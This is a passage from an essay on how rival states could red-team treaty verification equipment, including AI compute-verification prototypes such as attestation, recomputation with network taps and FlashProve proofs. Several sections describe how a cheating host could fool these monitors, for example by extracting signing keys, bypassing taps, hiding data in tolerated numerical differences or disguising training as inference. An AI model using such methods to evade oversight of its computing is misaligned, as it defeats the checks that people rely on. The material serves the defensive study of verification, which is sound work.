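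The rule assumes random trials, but a cheater does not choose attacks at random. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 possible attacks on a detector works, and a red team tries 300 at random, all of which fail. The rule correctly implies that at most about 1% of the attacks work. But there is a 70% chance that the team never tried the working attack, and a host that knows about it will succeed every time. The team would have to try 950 attacks to have a 95% chance of including that one. Real red teams also lack a complete list of attacks to draw from.

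Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. They recommend starting from everything already known about the event, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". A red team following this advice would state before the exercise how likely a flaw seems and how quickly it would expect to find one if it exists.

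### What a fruitless month is worth

Suppose an inspector is 80% sure that a device has a flaw that a cheater could use. If the flaw exists, a red team finds it at a rate *r* of 0.1 per person-month, or after ten person-months on average. The chance that the team misses an existing flaw for *t* person-months is then e^(−rt), and Bayes' rule gives the inspector's new belief:

P(flaw | nothing found) = 0.8e^(−rt) / (0.8e^(−rt) + 0.2)

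If a red team searches for ten person-months and finds nothing, the belief that a flaw exists falls only from 80% to about 60%. Lowering it to 5% takes about 43 person-months in total, or about 430 if the flaw is ten times harder to find. The last column of the next table is for an inspector who thinks these two rates of finding the flaw are equally likely.

| Fruitless person-months | Belief if r = 0.1 | Belief if r = 0.01 | Belief if either rate is equally likely |
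|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% | 72% |
| 43 | 5% | 72% | 57% |
| 430 | Almost 0% | 5% | 3% |

These rates and the 80% are guesses. Nobody seems to have published a measured rate for a verification device. In the third row, the same 43 months of failure could leave an inspector almost reassured or nearly as worried as before, depending on the guessed rate.

A state can afford the larger effort, since a hundred specialists would put in 430 person-months in a little over four months.

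The model also counts every month equally, so it makes some exercises look more thorough than they were. DARPA's 13,000 hours come to about 80 person-months, but most participants had barely learned how the processors worked by the time they stopped. Calendar time is an even worse measure. For example, SIKE was public for years before anyone with the right mathematical background examined it closely.

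Software testers have tried to estimate discovery rates from the tests themselves. They often use a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares this to an ecologist collecting insects in a rain forest. If many species have turned up only once, the next insect may well be new. If every species has turned up many times, few common ones remain unseen. The usual estimate of the chance that the next input does something new is

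behaviors seen exactly once / inputs tried

If a million inputs have produced 20 behaviors that occurred only once, the chance that the next input produces a new behavior is about 20 in a million. The chance that it triggers a flaw that would show up as a new behavior cannot be much higher. Böhme checked estimates of this kind on six security-critical programs, with more than eight months of fuzzing in total, and found them reasonably accurate.

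*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) is more skeptical, arguing that after 300 hours of fuzzing without a discovery, it is unclear what anyone should believe about the flaws that remain. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many they catch twice, but this method is hard to apply to software because two crashes may or may not have the same cause, and discoveries of flaws are not independent. The two positions are partly compatible, because predicting a tool's next discovery is easier than counting everything it has missed.

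*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that any such guarantee covers only flaws the tool can reach. If a phone app fails only when the battery is low, a fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery will never find the fault. Random inputs would likewise miss a hidden switch that responds to a long secret code. The estimates can therefore help an inspector decide when to stop running a particular tool, but they do not predict what a host's engineers would find.

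Blind tests with planted flaws, like those Brotz proposed, would give a more useful rate. If the organizers also timed the team, they could replace the guess of 0.1 with a measurement.

### Bounties as price signals

Another approach is to estimate a system's "cost to break", which *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. A manufacturer can offer a reward for every new flaw and repair each one until the reports stop. Anyone able to find another for less than the reward could profit by reporting it, so an unclaimed reward sets a lower bound on the cost. If the manufacturer does buy a flaw, the price sets an upper bound. A firm that offers $250 for flaws in its own product and gets none, then buys one in a rival's product for $100, can claim that its own is harder to break.

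An unclaimed bounty shows that a product costs at least that much to break only if outsiders thought the search was worthwhile. Suppose a product has a flaw that would take $20,000 of work to find, but outsiders see only a one-in-five chance that it has any flaw. They would need a reward of more than $100,000 to justify looking. A $50,000 bounty would go unclaimed, and the manufacturer would wrongly conclude that breaking the product costs at least $50,000. This error is larger for products with better reputations, because outsiders think they are less likely to have a flaw.

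Narrow rules have the same effect, as Swiss Post's unclaimed reward for undetected vote manipulation showed.

Ozment (2004) acknowledges in *Bug Auctions* that a bounty will not bring in flaws that are worth more on the black market than the reward, or flaws that the finder would rather use. A host that wants to cheat would rather use any flaw it finds in a warhead detector. The flaw is valuable to the host only while the inspector does not know about it, so no realistic reward would tempt the host to report it.

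Prices on the secret market suggest how much buyers will pay for exclusivity. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, cite a broker that reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone in 2024. Google paid just over $17 million for all the reports in its bounty program in 2025.

Some people who find flaws could not claim a reward. An engineer in the host's weapons laboratory who reported a flaw to foreign inspectors might be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. Outside researchers may also need a promise that nobody will sue them for testing. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a later economic model of bounties, finds that such promises can leave a firm worse off, so a manufacturer may have reason to refuse.

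Even an accurate estimate of the cost to break a system has to be compared with what an attacker could gain from repeated use of the attack. Schechter points out that a system costing $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief, unless the thief can use the same attack ten times. A host that has learned to fool a detector could use the method on every warhead it presents.

### What AI does to a budget

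AI models have sharply reduced the cost of finding flaws in software. For *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but they stress that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

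These are Anthropic's own figures, but the model's accuracy has some outside support. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, reports that independent firms assessed 1,752 of the model's findings and confirmed 90.6% of them.

Cheap runs help the side that can buy more of them. If each run has a one in a thousand chance of finding a flaw, a red team that buys 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of missing it. At the OpenBSD price, a host could buy 10,000 runs for $200,000 and would almost certainly find it.

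The model had OpenBSD's source code, which an inspector or a host may not have for every component. But AI agents can find flaws without source code. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) reports 39 previously unknown flaws in closed-source Windows components, which earned $203,000 in bounties. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) applies agents to firmware, the software built into devices, and finds that they work best when people divide the job into structured steps.

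AI may especially affect rare equipment. Developing an attack costs about the same whether a system has ten users or ten million, so attackers have concentrated on popular systems. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI makes obscure systems worth attacking too. Treaty detectors are among the most obscure, but states always had a reason to attack them, so the greater change may be that small red teams can now afford to look for their flaws as well.

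A suspected flaw is still a long way from a working attack. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost of a confirmed flaw as

(cost of generating reports + cost of checking them) / number of genuine flaws

Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports for $20,000, a specialist spends $200 worth of time checking each one, and 100 turn out to be genuine. Each confirmed flaw then costs $2,200, including $2,000 for checking. Models are also getting better at the later steps. Using flaws already found in Firefox, Anthropic's previous model produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks in a repeat of the experiment.

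Developers cannot keep these abilities from a state for long by restricting access to their best models. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, match closed models' scores on security benchmarks about eight months later.

In public records, Lbath and colleagues count 89,749 vulnerabilities disclosed from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Where the age of the code is known, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as the year before. Few records name the tool that found the flaw, so AI's share is uncertain. The time between disclosure and the first known attack has not shortened, but these statistics would not include a state's secret defeat of a verification device.

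### When to repeat a test

In the effort model, better tools raise the rate of discovery. Suppose a team spent 43 person-months on a device in 2020 and found nothing. That was good evidence against a flaw findable at a rate of 0.1 per person-month, but weak evidence against one findable at 0.01. If AI has since made the harder flaw ten times easier to find, a host now needs only a tenth of the effort to find it, and the 2020 result doesn't reflect that change. Repeating the test with current tools would rule out much more with the same effort.

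Blair and McCrory recommended repeating penetration tests throughout a system's life, because people keep discovering new weaknesses and adversaries improve. They also expected nuclear safeguards equipment to stay in service for a long time, so a single test before deployment may have to cover many generations of attack tools. Results about software, cryptography and chip designs probably go out of date fastest, because language models are much more useful for attacking these than for opening a seal or digging a salt cavity.

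Good records make it easier to decide which tests to repeat. A 2026 commentary in SC Media describes AI evaluations in which the agreed scope was correct but the test environment was set up incorrectly. In one, the testers told a model that it had no internet access when it did. The commentary recommends keeping a dated record of each run, with the software version and network settings, so that evaluators who discover a fault can tell which earlier results it affects. If a red team recorded the device version, the tools and the hours spent on each component, later users could judge which of its failed attacks are still evidence of the device's security.

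### Whether limited tests are worthless

A red team with a small budget can be worth funding because a successful attack can expose a serious flaw, even though a failed one proves little and goes out of date. The attack on Rainbow needed one laptop and a weekend, and it kept a weak signature scheme from becoming a standard. But nobody should treat a failed attack as a certificate, as Swiss Post did when it advertised that thousands of hackers had failed.

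A red team can also use limited tests to rank options without showing that any of them is secure. Sandia describes a method called analytical red teaming, in which the team maps the routes from each point of access to each harmful outcome and orders them by difficulty. Blair and McCrory note that many routes often pass through one component, so redesigning it closes them all. To compare two devices fairly, the same team should spend similar effort on each. Otherwise, a device that nobody has examined will look better. Ozment gives the example of a company that has never paid anyone to look for flaws and so can boast that none have been reported.

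Finally, an inspector can compare the cost of a successful attack with what the host would gain by cheating. The 2025 attacks on server processors, for example, needed less than $1,000 of equipment. That figure is only an upper limit, since another team may find a cheaper way, but it is already too low to deter a state.

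## Who should run the red team when rivals must trust the result

A failed attack is evidence of security only if the red team tried hard and reported everything it found. Both depend partly on who employs the team and what result the employer hopes for.

### What each party wants from the test

The builder of a verification device usually wants it to pass, which distorts the result if the builder picks the attackers, sets the scope or decides what to publish. But a builder that would have to pay for flaws discovered later has a reason to want them found early.

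The sponsor, such as the ministry paying for the device, may care more about its schedule. A serious flaw found shortly before a treaty enters into force is expensive and embarrassing. If the sponsor can change the rules during the test without outsiders noticing, it may be tempted to cut the test short or forbid the most damaging attacks.

Opponents of a treaty want the verification technology to fail its test, and they can bring this about by giving the red team more access than a host would have or by demanding a certainty that no device can provide. According to a War on the Rocks article on AI agreements, domestic opponents can use any remaining uncertainty to demand still more assurance. The article also notes that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how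 much uncertainty to accept, so a better instrument would not necessarily have closed the gap.

A state that finds a flaw has reason to keep it secret if it wants the option of cheating and expects to gain more from using the flaw than it would lose if its rival found it too. Under a treaty that binds both sides, each state is host and inspector in turn, so a state that intends to comply is better off getting the flaw fixed.

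A motive to report no flaws is more dangerous than a motive to report them. If an opponent of the treaty reports a successful attack, others can repeat it and check whether the conditions were fair. But if a team reports that it found nothing, repeating the search won't show whether the team was lazy or kept a discovery to itself.

### Guards who saw the attack plan

On June 26, 2003, guards defended Y-12, an American nuclear-weapons plant in Tennessee, against four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site manager suspicious. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that two members of the guard force had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did or told others to do. The inspectors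 concluded that nobody should rely on the results.

They also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors at the Oak Ridge sites. Several described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. Managers had told defenders which building and wall the attackers would target and whether to expect a diversion. Guards had put tape, mud or Vaseline over the sensors that registered simulated gunshots. Someone had followed the attackers while they toured the buildings to prepare.

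The inspectors found the testimony compelling but had no documents to support it. Two employees of Wackenhut, the company that had supplied the guards since 2000, denied passing on secret information. They said training focused on the most vulnerable parts of the site, which the tests also targeted, so a colleague might mistake ordinary preparation for a leak. This could explain why guards practiced at the right building, but not why two of them watched the simulations.

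Wackenhut's staff had helped plan the tests they took part in, and the inspectors recommended separating the two jobs more strictly. Nine years later, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) described another leak at Y-12. The government had emailed a written test to the plant's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. It eventually reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid". The investigators doubted the guard company's claim that nobody had meant to cheat, but could not disprove it.

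The 2003 leak was discovered because someone had predicted the outcome. Without that prediction, the four victories would have looked like evidence of good security.

### One company as guard and attacker

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian reactors in the United States, tests their guards with mock attacks. In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying body, hired Wackenhut to supply the attackers nationwide. Wackenhut already guarded about half the plants. POGO, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a "blatant conflict of interest". One NRC manager wondered whether the company would attack plants guarded by its competitors more aggressively than those it guarded itself.

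The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) describes how the arrangement came about. The NRC would have needed about 40 new employees to form its own team, and could not have hired and trained them by its October 2004 deadline. The Energy Department had offered to supply a team, but NRC staff left the offer out of the options they sent to the commissioners. The industry feared that a permanent team would become more skilled than the attackers that plants had to be able to repel. The concern is fair, but a company that only wanted to pass the tests would raise it too.

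Wackenhut replied that the NRC controlled and judged the exercises, and that any security company would have faced the same suspicion. It had the attackers' manager report directly to the chief executive rather than to the head of the guards. About a third of the attackers came from other companies, and none attacked the plant where they normally worked. One commissioner pointed out that the earlier system had been worse, because plants had used their own guards as attackers.

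The inspector general considered these steps reasonable and thought the NRC's inspectors could probably detect irregularities. But he found no way to guarantee that the two halves of the company kept their secrets from each other, and the NRC had no power to enforce the company's promises. The main protection was that a regulator chose the targets, approved the attack plans and watched the exercises, and rival states have no common regulator to do this.

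### The Millennium Challenge war game

In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command spent $250 million on Millennium Challenge, a three-week war game to assess new ideas for fast, high-technology warfare. The command's head, General Buck Kernan, promised beforehand that the opposing force could win. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the 90-person opposing force. Zenko (2015) recounts in *Millennium Challenge* that Van Riper struck first, with missiles and speedboats full of explosives, and sank 19 American ships in about ten minutes.

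The controllers refloated the virtual ships. According to Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), they counted only four as destroyed, a number based on the minimum the American side needed to continue. A fault in the simulation had stopped the Americans from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, but a retired naval officer who removed all hits from those missiles concluded that only one more ship would have survived.

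After that, the controllers increasingly restricted Van Riper. They forbade him to fire on certain transport aircraft or to use chemical weapons. Rules that changed repeatedly barred his forces from starting a major attack for 12 hours of every day. The exercise director began giving orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, and Van Riper stepped down as commander on the sixth day. When the American side could not assemble a strong enough force to take four defended islands, the controllers had the defenders of two of them surrender.

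Kernan replied that he had little choice, because real troops were waiting to practice a forced landing and were available for only 36 hours. He also told Van Riper that a real opponent would never have acted as he did. Kernan's deputy denied that "the books were cooked", and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said nobody had rigged the game. Yet the command admitted in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that "the end state was scripted".

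Refloating the ships was defensible, since participants had already learned from the attack and the troops could not wait. Officials' later claim that the game had validated every major concept was harder to justify. Van Riper had his own motives, as a prominent skeptic of those concepts who, according to Zenko, set out to expose their shortcomings. But the American commander accepted the defeat and said that everyone had learned from it.

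Van Riper's report is also a useful model for other red teams. He listed each restriction and rated how much it limited what the game could show. He considered the effect of biased news coverage in the scenario minor, but called the effect of losing a free-thinking enemy "very significant". He advised readers to draw no conclusions from the apparent success of the American missile defenses.

### Findings that stay with the sponsor

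Van Riper gave six copies of the report to senior leaders at the command and got no response. The public learned of the dispute from a leaked email he had sent to colleagues. The report stayed secret until 2024, when the Pentagon released part of it, 11 years after a researcher had asked for it (National Security Archive, 2024). Despite the secrecy, the command's credibility never recovered, according to Anderson and Dilegge (2015) in *Six Rules for Wargaming*. Anderson had been a member of the red team.

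Indifference was a bigger obstacle than secrecy for Johnston's seal testers. They published their totals, but managers rarely adopted even the cheap remedies. An independent red team therefore achieves little unless someone has to respond to its findings. Manufacturers are reluctant to publicize countermeasures, which is reasonable when the threat is ordinary thieves but less so under a treaty, because a host could find the weaknesses anyway.

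### How Beijing read Nvidia's chips

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chipmaker, over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, an AI chip it sold to China. The concern was that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely (Fortune, 2025). The regulator also asked for supporting documents.

According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the Chinese regulator cited as evidence US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts' descriptions of tracking and remote shutdown as mature technologies. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) notes that the lawmakers' proposal was apparently the Chip Security Act. The regulator did not describe any test that had found a backdoor in an H20.

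Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that the company's chips had any of these features and argued that adding them would help hackers. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws. A denial cannot prove that a hidden function is absent. Nvidia recommended "independent validation", but a tester with no ties to the company may still not be independent of the US government.

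Beijing may also have wanted to bargain over trade or steer buyers toward Chinese chips, so the episode doesn't establish what its regulator believed. But it shows that a state can treat a rival's public debate about monitoring features as grounds for suspecting hidden ones. An AI agreement might require chips to report their location or use, and China would have little reason to accept an American red team's assurance that an American chip did nothing else.

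### The arrangements open to rivals

Rivals could each use a national team, form a joint one, invite outsiders or pay the public to look for flaws. Secrecy limits all four options. The United States and Russia could tell each other about a faulty lamp without breaking the NPT's ban on helping non-nuclear states build warheads. But if a red team found that a particular arrangement of plutonium and shielding matched a secret warhead template, explaining the attack would reveal something about the warhead, which national secrecy laws could forbid even between two nuclear powers. The NPT does not cover AI chips, but trade secrets, export controls and classified computing could cause similar problems.

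| Arrangement | Who sees the findings | Who can suppress them | What the law may keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate national teams | Each team's own government | That government | Little, until the governments exchange findings |
| Joint team | Both governments, if members share what they notice | Either government, by withholding its members' ideas or blocking a report | Each side's state secrets |
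| Third-state or international team | The team and whoever its mandate names | The governments that fund it or control access | State secrets, and weapon designs if members come from states without nuclear weapons |
| Public bounty | The finder, then the organizer | The organizer, unless finders may publish; the finder, by selling or using the flaw | All secret equipment and data |

If each country runs its own red team, neither government has to trust the other's. Each government tests its own copies of the equipment and decides whether it is satisfied. But a host's team will probably keep a useful flaw secret, so the inspector depends on its own team to find it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends parallel work of this kind on AI safety, with limited sharing between the United States and China, and Brookings suggests that the two countries exchange testing protocols and red-teaming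 techniques. Both proposals concern the dangers of AI models, but the idea could extend to verification equipment, since describing a method of attack in general terms reveals less than describing a working attack.

A joint team lets both sides see an attack succeed, but its members have reason to hold back their best ideas, because each attack they demonstrate teaches the other side how to cheat. Even Britain and the United States quarreled over who should authenticate equipment. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes American and Chinese authors, discuss how to advance "mutually trusted R&D" on verification,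 though they say that workable arrangements need more research and testing.

A third state has less to gain from hiding a flaw, unless it is an ally of one side. Norway's work with Britain suggests that a team from a state without nuclear weapons can contribute if it uses harmless substitutes for secret objects. An international body could also employ the attackers. The War on the Rocks article imagines a jointly run secretariat that receives records of AI chip use, and proposes that the inspected state be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. The same rule could apply to a red team. According to the article, it is still "conjecture" that anyone can cleanly separate evidence of compliance from secrets against a determined state.

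Public bounties attract the most people but suit only the parts that governments can publish, such as a cryptographic protocol or an open chip design.

Separate national teams therefore seem the best choice for testing secret equipment, and public attacks for testing everything else. A joint team would still be useful for repeating attacks that one side has reported, because its members would not have to reveal any new ideas.

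### Partial remedies

Before a test starts, the parties could agree in writing on its scope, access and duration and on what counts as a defeat, and each keep a copy. A sponsor could still change the rules halfway through, as in Millennium Challenge, but the other side would see the change. The attacks have to stay secret from the defenders, as the leaks at Y-12 show. A written forecast of the result would also help, because a surprising success would then prompt questions.

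If both governments agreed to publish the results, a sponsor would find it harder to hide a failure. Both could receive every finding on a fixed date, with the details of unrepaired flaws withheld from the public. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Lucid Computing, a startup testing AI verification equipment, has a government-funded red team that controls the test plan and publishes negative findings. A publication rule would not reveal a flaw that a team member had reported only to his or her own government.

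Paying a red team for each confirmed finding gives it a reason to keep looking. Wackenhut had the opposite incentive at Oak Ridge, because its fee depended partly on the Energy Department's evaluation of its guards. But paying per finding can also encourage teams to submit many trivial reports.

Organizers can test whether a red team is trying by planting flaws. Suppose they hide five flaws in a device, and a diligent team has an 80% chance of finding each one, while an idle team has a 20% chance. The diligent team then has a 74% chance of finding at least four, and the idle team has less than a 1% chance.

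Planted flaws can also make it riskier to hide a real discovery. If a team finds five planted flaws and one real one, cannot tell them apart, and withholds one at random for its government, it has a five in six chance of withholding a planted flaw. The organizers would notice that a planted flaw was missing from the team's report, though they might take it for an honest miss. The team must not have a clean copy of the device, because comparing the two would reveal which flaws were planted.

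If rivals cannot agree on a neutral organizer, each could plant flaws in copies of the technology for the other's red team to find, and the copies could be destroyed afterwards. Each side would then learn how skilled the other's attackers are, which some governments might be unwilling to reveal.

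## Testing AI verification prototypes the same way

Equipment for verifying AI agreements is still at the prototype stage, so rivals could agree on how to test it before any treaty depends on it. Tom Milton estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that about 15 engineers worldwide work full time on AI verification and that technical research in the field has cost less than £15 million. Milton runs Amodo, a British company that builds such equipment, and was asking the British government for support, so he had reason to stress how neglected the field is.

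### What an inspector would check, and against whom

A developer trains an AI model by running thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. An agreement might limit training, or let developers serve only models that had passed safety tests. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that advanced AI requires computing power, so the chips are a natural place to check compliance with either rule.

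*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, examines three things an inspector might want to know: where the chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether the model that evaluators tested is the real one. Amodo adds a fourth, whether training follows the agreed code and data.

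Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could check on each other, so they assume that the cheater is a "sophisticated and well-resourced" state. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, assumes that the host is a government that colludes with all its domestic companies and has the best cyberattack skills in the world. It also assumes that the inspector is just as capable and wants to steal the host's weights and code.

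Even such a host has a weakness, because it wants to stay in the agreement and must therefore cheat without being noticed. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography, under which cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

With a 10% chance of detection, the loss from being caught would have to be more than ten times the gain to deter cheating. But the host can lower that chance. As Cankaya acknowledges, it can build a replica of the verification system, rehearse attacks in secret and use only those that work reliably. A red team has to do the same to imitate the host.

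### Four ways to check a data center

The first method is attestation, which could cover a chip's location as well as the model it is running. The chip would show roughly where it is by using its signing key to answer messages from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within a thousandth of a second of the message being sent must come from less than 150 kilometers away. Scher and Thiergart identify the key as the main weakness. A host that extracted it could answer for the chip from another place.

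Recomputation does not depend on accurate reports from the host's chips. In Cankaya's design, a tap on the network cable monitors everything that enters and leaves a group of servers. It sends the inspector only hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data changes, while the host keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the host must feed the matching data into a sealed group of computers at the host's site, where each party has its own machines. These machines repeat the declared work, compare the results and release a verdict only if the results agree. The host fails the check if it cannot produce data that matches a hash.

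The inspector can catch large-scale cheating by repeating a small share of the work. If the inspector re-runs a share *s* of all tasks and the host has falsified *k* of them, the chance of picking at least one false task is

P = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

An inspector who re-runs 1% of tasks has a 95% chance of re-running at least one of 300 that the host falsified. The calculation assumes that all traffic passes through the taps and that re-running a false task always exposes it, so a determined host would attack those two assumptions.

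Exposing a false task is difficult because even an honest re-run can produce different text. *AViD Workshop 2026* explains that graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then leads to slightly different results. Inspectors who demand an exact match will accuse honest hosts, but if they tolerate differences, a host can hide data in them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that existing prototypes leave enough slack for developers to work around some limits on training. This argument is theoretical, but a red team could test it.

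The sealed computers raise an old problem, because two sides that distrust each other must both trust the same equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a data center that both sides have verified. According to the paper, checks on data centers could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Cankaya tries to avoid the need for it by having each side trust only its own processors. The two sides would jointly inspect simple parts without any electronics, such as fused glass fibers that split a light signal in two. Cankaya doubts that seals or tamper-detecting circuits alone can protect the installation, so it would still need cameras and guards.

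Power measurement is the crudest of the four. Sensors outside the servers record the servers' electricity use, and inspectors try to infer from it what kind of work the servers are doing. The readings reveal few commercial secrets, and a host cannot falsify them just by corrupting its own software, but it could make forbidden work draw power in a pattern that looks like permitted work. Scher and Thiergart expect this inference to be difficult when the host is a state.

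A host can give the inspector a cryptographic proof that it performed a particular calculation. The inspector can check the proof without repeating the calculation or seeing the model's weights.

### What attackers have tried

The best-known early failure was "proof-of-learning", which researchers proposed in 2021 as a way to verify training. A developer saves snapshots of a model during training, and an auditor repeats some of the steps between them. The auditor had to accept small differences between its results and the developer's, and other researchers soon used that tolerance to forge records that passed. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* later presented a method that lets an auditor repeat the training on other hardware and expect the same result. The method relies on a third-party auditor that the client trusts, such as a nonprofit organization,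 so rival states would first have to find an auditor they both trusted.

Attackers have since done most damage to attestation, by extracting keys from server processors with cheap equipment. The other methods have had much less hostile testing:

| Method | What it could show | How a host might defeat it | Hostile testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Which model a chip is running, and roughly where | Extracting the signing key | University researchers extracted keys in 2025 |
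| Recomputation | Whether sampled work matches the host's declaration | Bypassing the taps, or hiding data in tolerated differences | Not started, by Lucid's account |
| Power measurement | The rough type and amount of work | Faking readings, or disguising the work | Planned by Lucid |
| Cryptographic proof | Which model produced a reply | Exploiting errors in the checking software | Mainly developers' own checks |

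The entry for recomputation comes from Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, which summarizes Amodo's *Verification SitRep*, a progress report on the field. According to Lucid, the SitRep finds significant progress on the algorithms but rates several other parts of a recomputation system as "not on track", including the security of the computers that repeat the work, physical security and ways to ensure the taps are installed correctly. It lists red-teaming of recomputation as not started. Both companies build verification equipment and benefit from the impression that much remains to be done, but they are also admitting that nobody has seriously attacked a system they want governments to adopt.

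Amodo is building a recomputation pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Milton suggests that Britain's AI Security Institute try to disguise training as inference on such a system. He calls this a "stretch goal" for after the institute has reviewed the designs. It would be better to try this early, since a successful disguise might force the designers to change what the taps record.

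### FlashProve and the limits of its proofs

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights. For each reply, it can then generate a proof that anyone can check against the fingerprint, the request and the reply. Under an agreement, evaluators could test a model, keep its fingerprint and later demand proofs that the host was still serving the same model.

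Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, and reported these results:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of proving on one Nvidia H100 chip | About 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | About 19 megabytes |
| Time to check it on an ordinary processor | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Preparation | 39 minutes for every 16 million requests or so |
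| Chip time, compared with ordinary processing | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds, which is over 5,000 times faster, though the two systems may not have run on the same hardware. The company Attestable reports speeds of 53 to 77 tokens a second with a different model but has not published its code.

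Proving every reply would take 72 to 94 times the normal computing, which is too much for a host, but it could prove a random sample. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add 7% to 9% to its computing, and a host that used a different model for 3,000 replies would have a 95% chance of being asked to prove at least one of them. Cankaya wants verification to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Sampling one reply in 10,000 would bring the extra computing below 1%, but the host could then use a different model for ten times as many replies at the same risk.

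Anthropic used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish three properties of the protocol. Completeness means that a correct proof passes, which guards against false alarms. Soundness means that a host has practically no chance of passing with a false statement, which guards against defeats. Zero-knowledge means that the proof does not reveal the weights.

These guarantees apply to the protocol written in Lean. The developers wrote a reference verifier that accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. Users would normally run a faster C++ verifier, which has no such guarantee, though it agreed with the reference version on every test proof. The program that generates the proofs has no formal guarantee either. Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

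A red team should probably start by comparing the fast verifier with the reference verifier. One of the Swiss voting flaws was a programming omission that a proof about the intended protocol would not reveal. Checking that the two verifiers agree on test proofs is a functional test, but an attacker would look for a false proof that the fast verifier accepts and the reference verifier rejects.

FlashProve also checks a slightly different model from the one people use. The version it checks calculates with whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring token, while ordinary services use decimal fractions and often choose among tokens at random. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a test of 192 replies produced by conventional calculation, none of which matched the whole-number model's choices at every position. An inspector who insisted on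 an exact match would have rejected all 192, even though nobody had swapped the model. A rule that allows some deviations gives weaker assurance.

The prototype has other limits that matter for a treaty. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than a long conversation, and works only on "mixture-of-experts" models, which use part of their network for each token. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture. Infobae reports that the time taken to generate a proof might also leak information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left for later. A host would therefore have its own reasons to want a red team. Anthropic describes the code as a research artifact that it does not maintain.

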